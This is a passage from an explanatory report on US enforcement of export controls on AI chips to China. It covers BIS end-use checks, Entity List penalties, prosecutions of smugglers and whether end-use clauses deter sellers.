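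*Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that an unnamed Chinese national pleaded guilty in January, probably in this case. In June a judge sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The original charge carried a maximum of 20 years.

### Inspectors abroad

BIS has few people to visit foreign buyers. In early 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia, the region through which most of these chips allegedly passed. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it completed more than 1,000 end-use checks a year worldwide, on all kinds of goods. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover enforcement, licensing and rule-writing, a thirteenth of what the front company in the Super Micro case allegedly spent on servers.

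BIS cannot visit a data centre in China unannounced, so the operator has time to prepare. Under an understanding reached in 2004, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials attend them.

BIS tightened its response to blocked checks in October 2022, on the same day it announced the supercomputer clause. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it can start moving the company to the Entity List.

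This policy soon had some effect. In December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after the Chinese ministry allowed checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed them. The threat of being moved to the Entity List gives an established company a reason to press its government to allow a check. It is a much weaker incentive for a front company, because its owners can close it and register another within four months.

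### Whether the clauses deter anyone

Supporters can argue that a lack of prosecutions may mean an end-use clause is working. Large companies have a lot to lose, so their lawyers stop doubtful sales before officials hear of them. If a company keeps selling, BIS can send it an is-informed letter or put the buyer on the Entity List without a trial.

Cadence's compliance staff looked into a customer, CSCC, in 2020 because BIS had just changed section 744.21, the rule on military uses and users in China. They found no public record that CSCC existed, noticed the university email addresses, and ended the sales within a few months of the rule change. Five years of Entity List restrictions had not stopped the sales. BIS did not send Cadence a letter about CSCC until November 2021, more than a year after the sales ended.

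Super Micro's hold on Megaspeed also supports the argument, since it came 21 months before BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. If the allegations against Liaw are true, though, the hold stopped the company's ordinary sales process but didn't stop Liaw, one of its founders. Companies and their salespeople can have different interests. Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 servers and "Catch up the early market share!", and the Cadence salesperson earned commissions while the company bore the legal risk.

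The H20 case is harder for supporters of the clauses to explain. The supercomputer clause was in force throughout 2024, yet Nvidia kept taking large Chinese orders for the chip until BIS sent its notice. The power to send notices clearly matters, but the clause alone seems to have had little effect on Nvidia, the most important seller.

Large companies sometimes disobey even specific warnings. In September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, that it needed a licence for certain sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC because of the risk of military use, according to Mondaq. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied Materials nevertheless shipped $126 million of equipment to China illegally through a Korean subsidiary, Fortune (2026) reports. In February 2026, BIS announced a penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal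 maximum for a penalty based on that value.

*$253M Settlement Raises the Bar on Re-Exports* (McBride and Dibble, 2026) explains that the company's emails and checklists about the overseas route became evidence against it. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, had paid a larger civil penalty of $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei, according to Thompson Hine (2023). Both companies had lawyers and much to lose. Both cases concerned sales to a named buyer, which is easier to check than how a product is used.

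The chance of a penalty matters more than its size. Suppose a seller makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales and risks a two-dollar penalty for each. It expects to lose money only if the chance of being caught is above one in four. A ban on exports or a prison sentence would change this calculation for most companies, but violations of an end-use clause are also harder to detect, because the goods can be misused without leaving the location listed in the paperwork.

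Critics reply that careful companies bear the burden of the clauses while evaders ignore them. This burden is hard to measure because licence application counts leave out the time sellers spend questioning customers and the sales they turn down. For example, a seller might refuse a Chinese university that wants a small cluster for weather research, and nobody else would hear about it.

Evaders often have little to lose from a fine. The US attorney in Houston called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", Dennis reports. Even an ordinary small business may be unable to pay. Coastal, a semiconductor-equipment company, sold EAR99 goods to listed SMIC subsidiaries. BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty, then suspended it because the company had limited means, according to Mondaq. BIS alleged that Coastal either had no formal compliance procedures or did not know it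 needed a licence.

The defendants in the smuggling cases were accused of breaking rules on products and destinations, so the cases don't show that end-use clauses are especially easy to evade. But they show how much work it takes to evade those other rules, since the alleged schemes involved front companies, false labels and thousands of replica servers. A buyer evading the supercomputer clause would only need to make a false statement about how it will use the processors.
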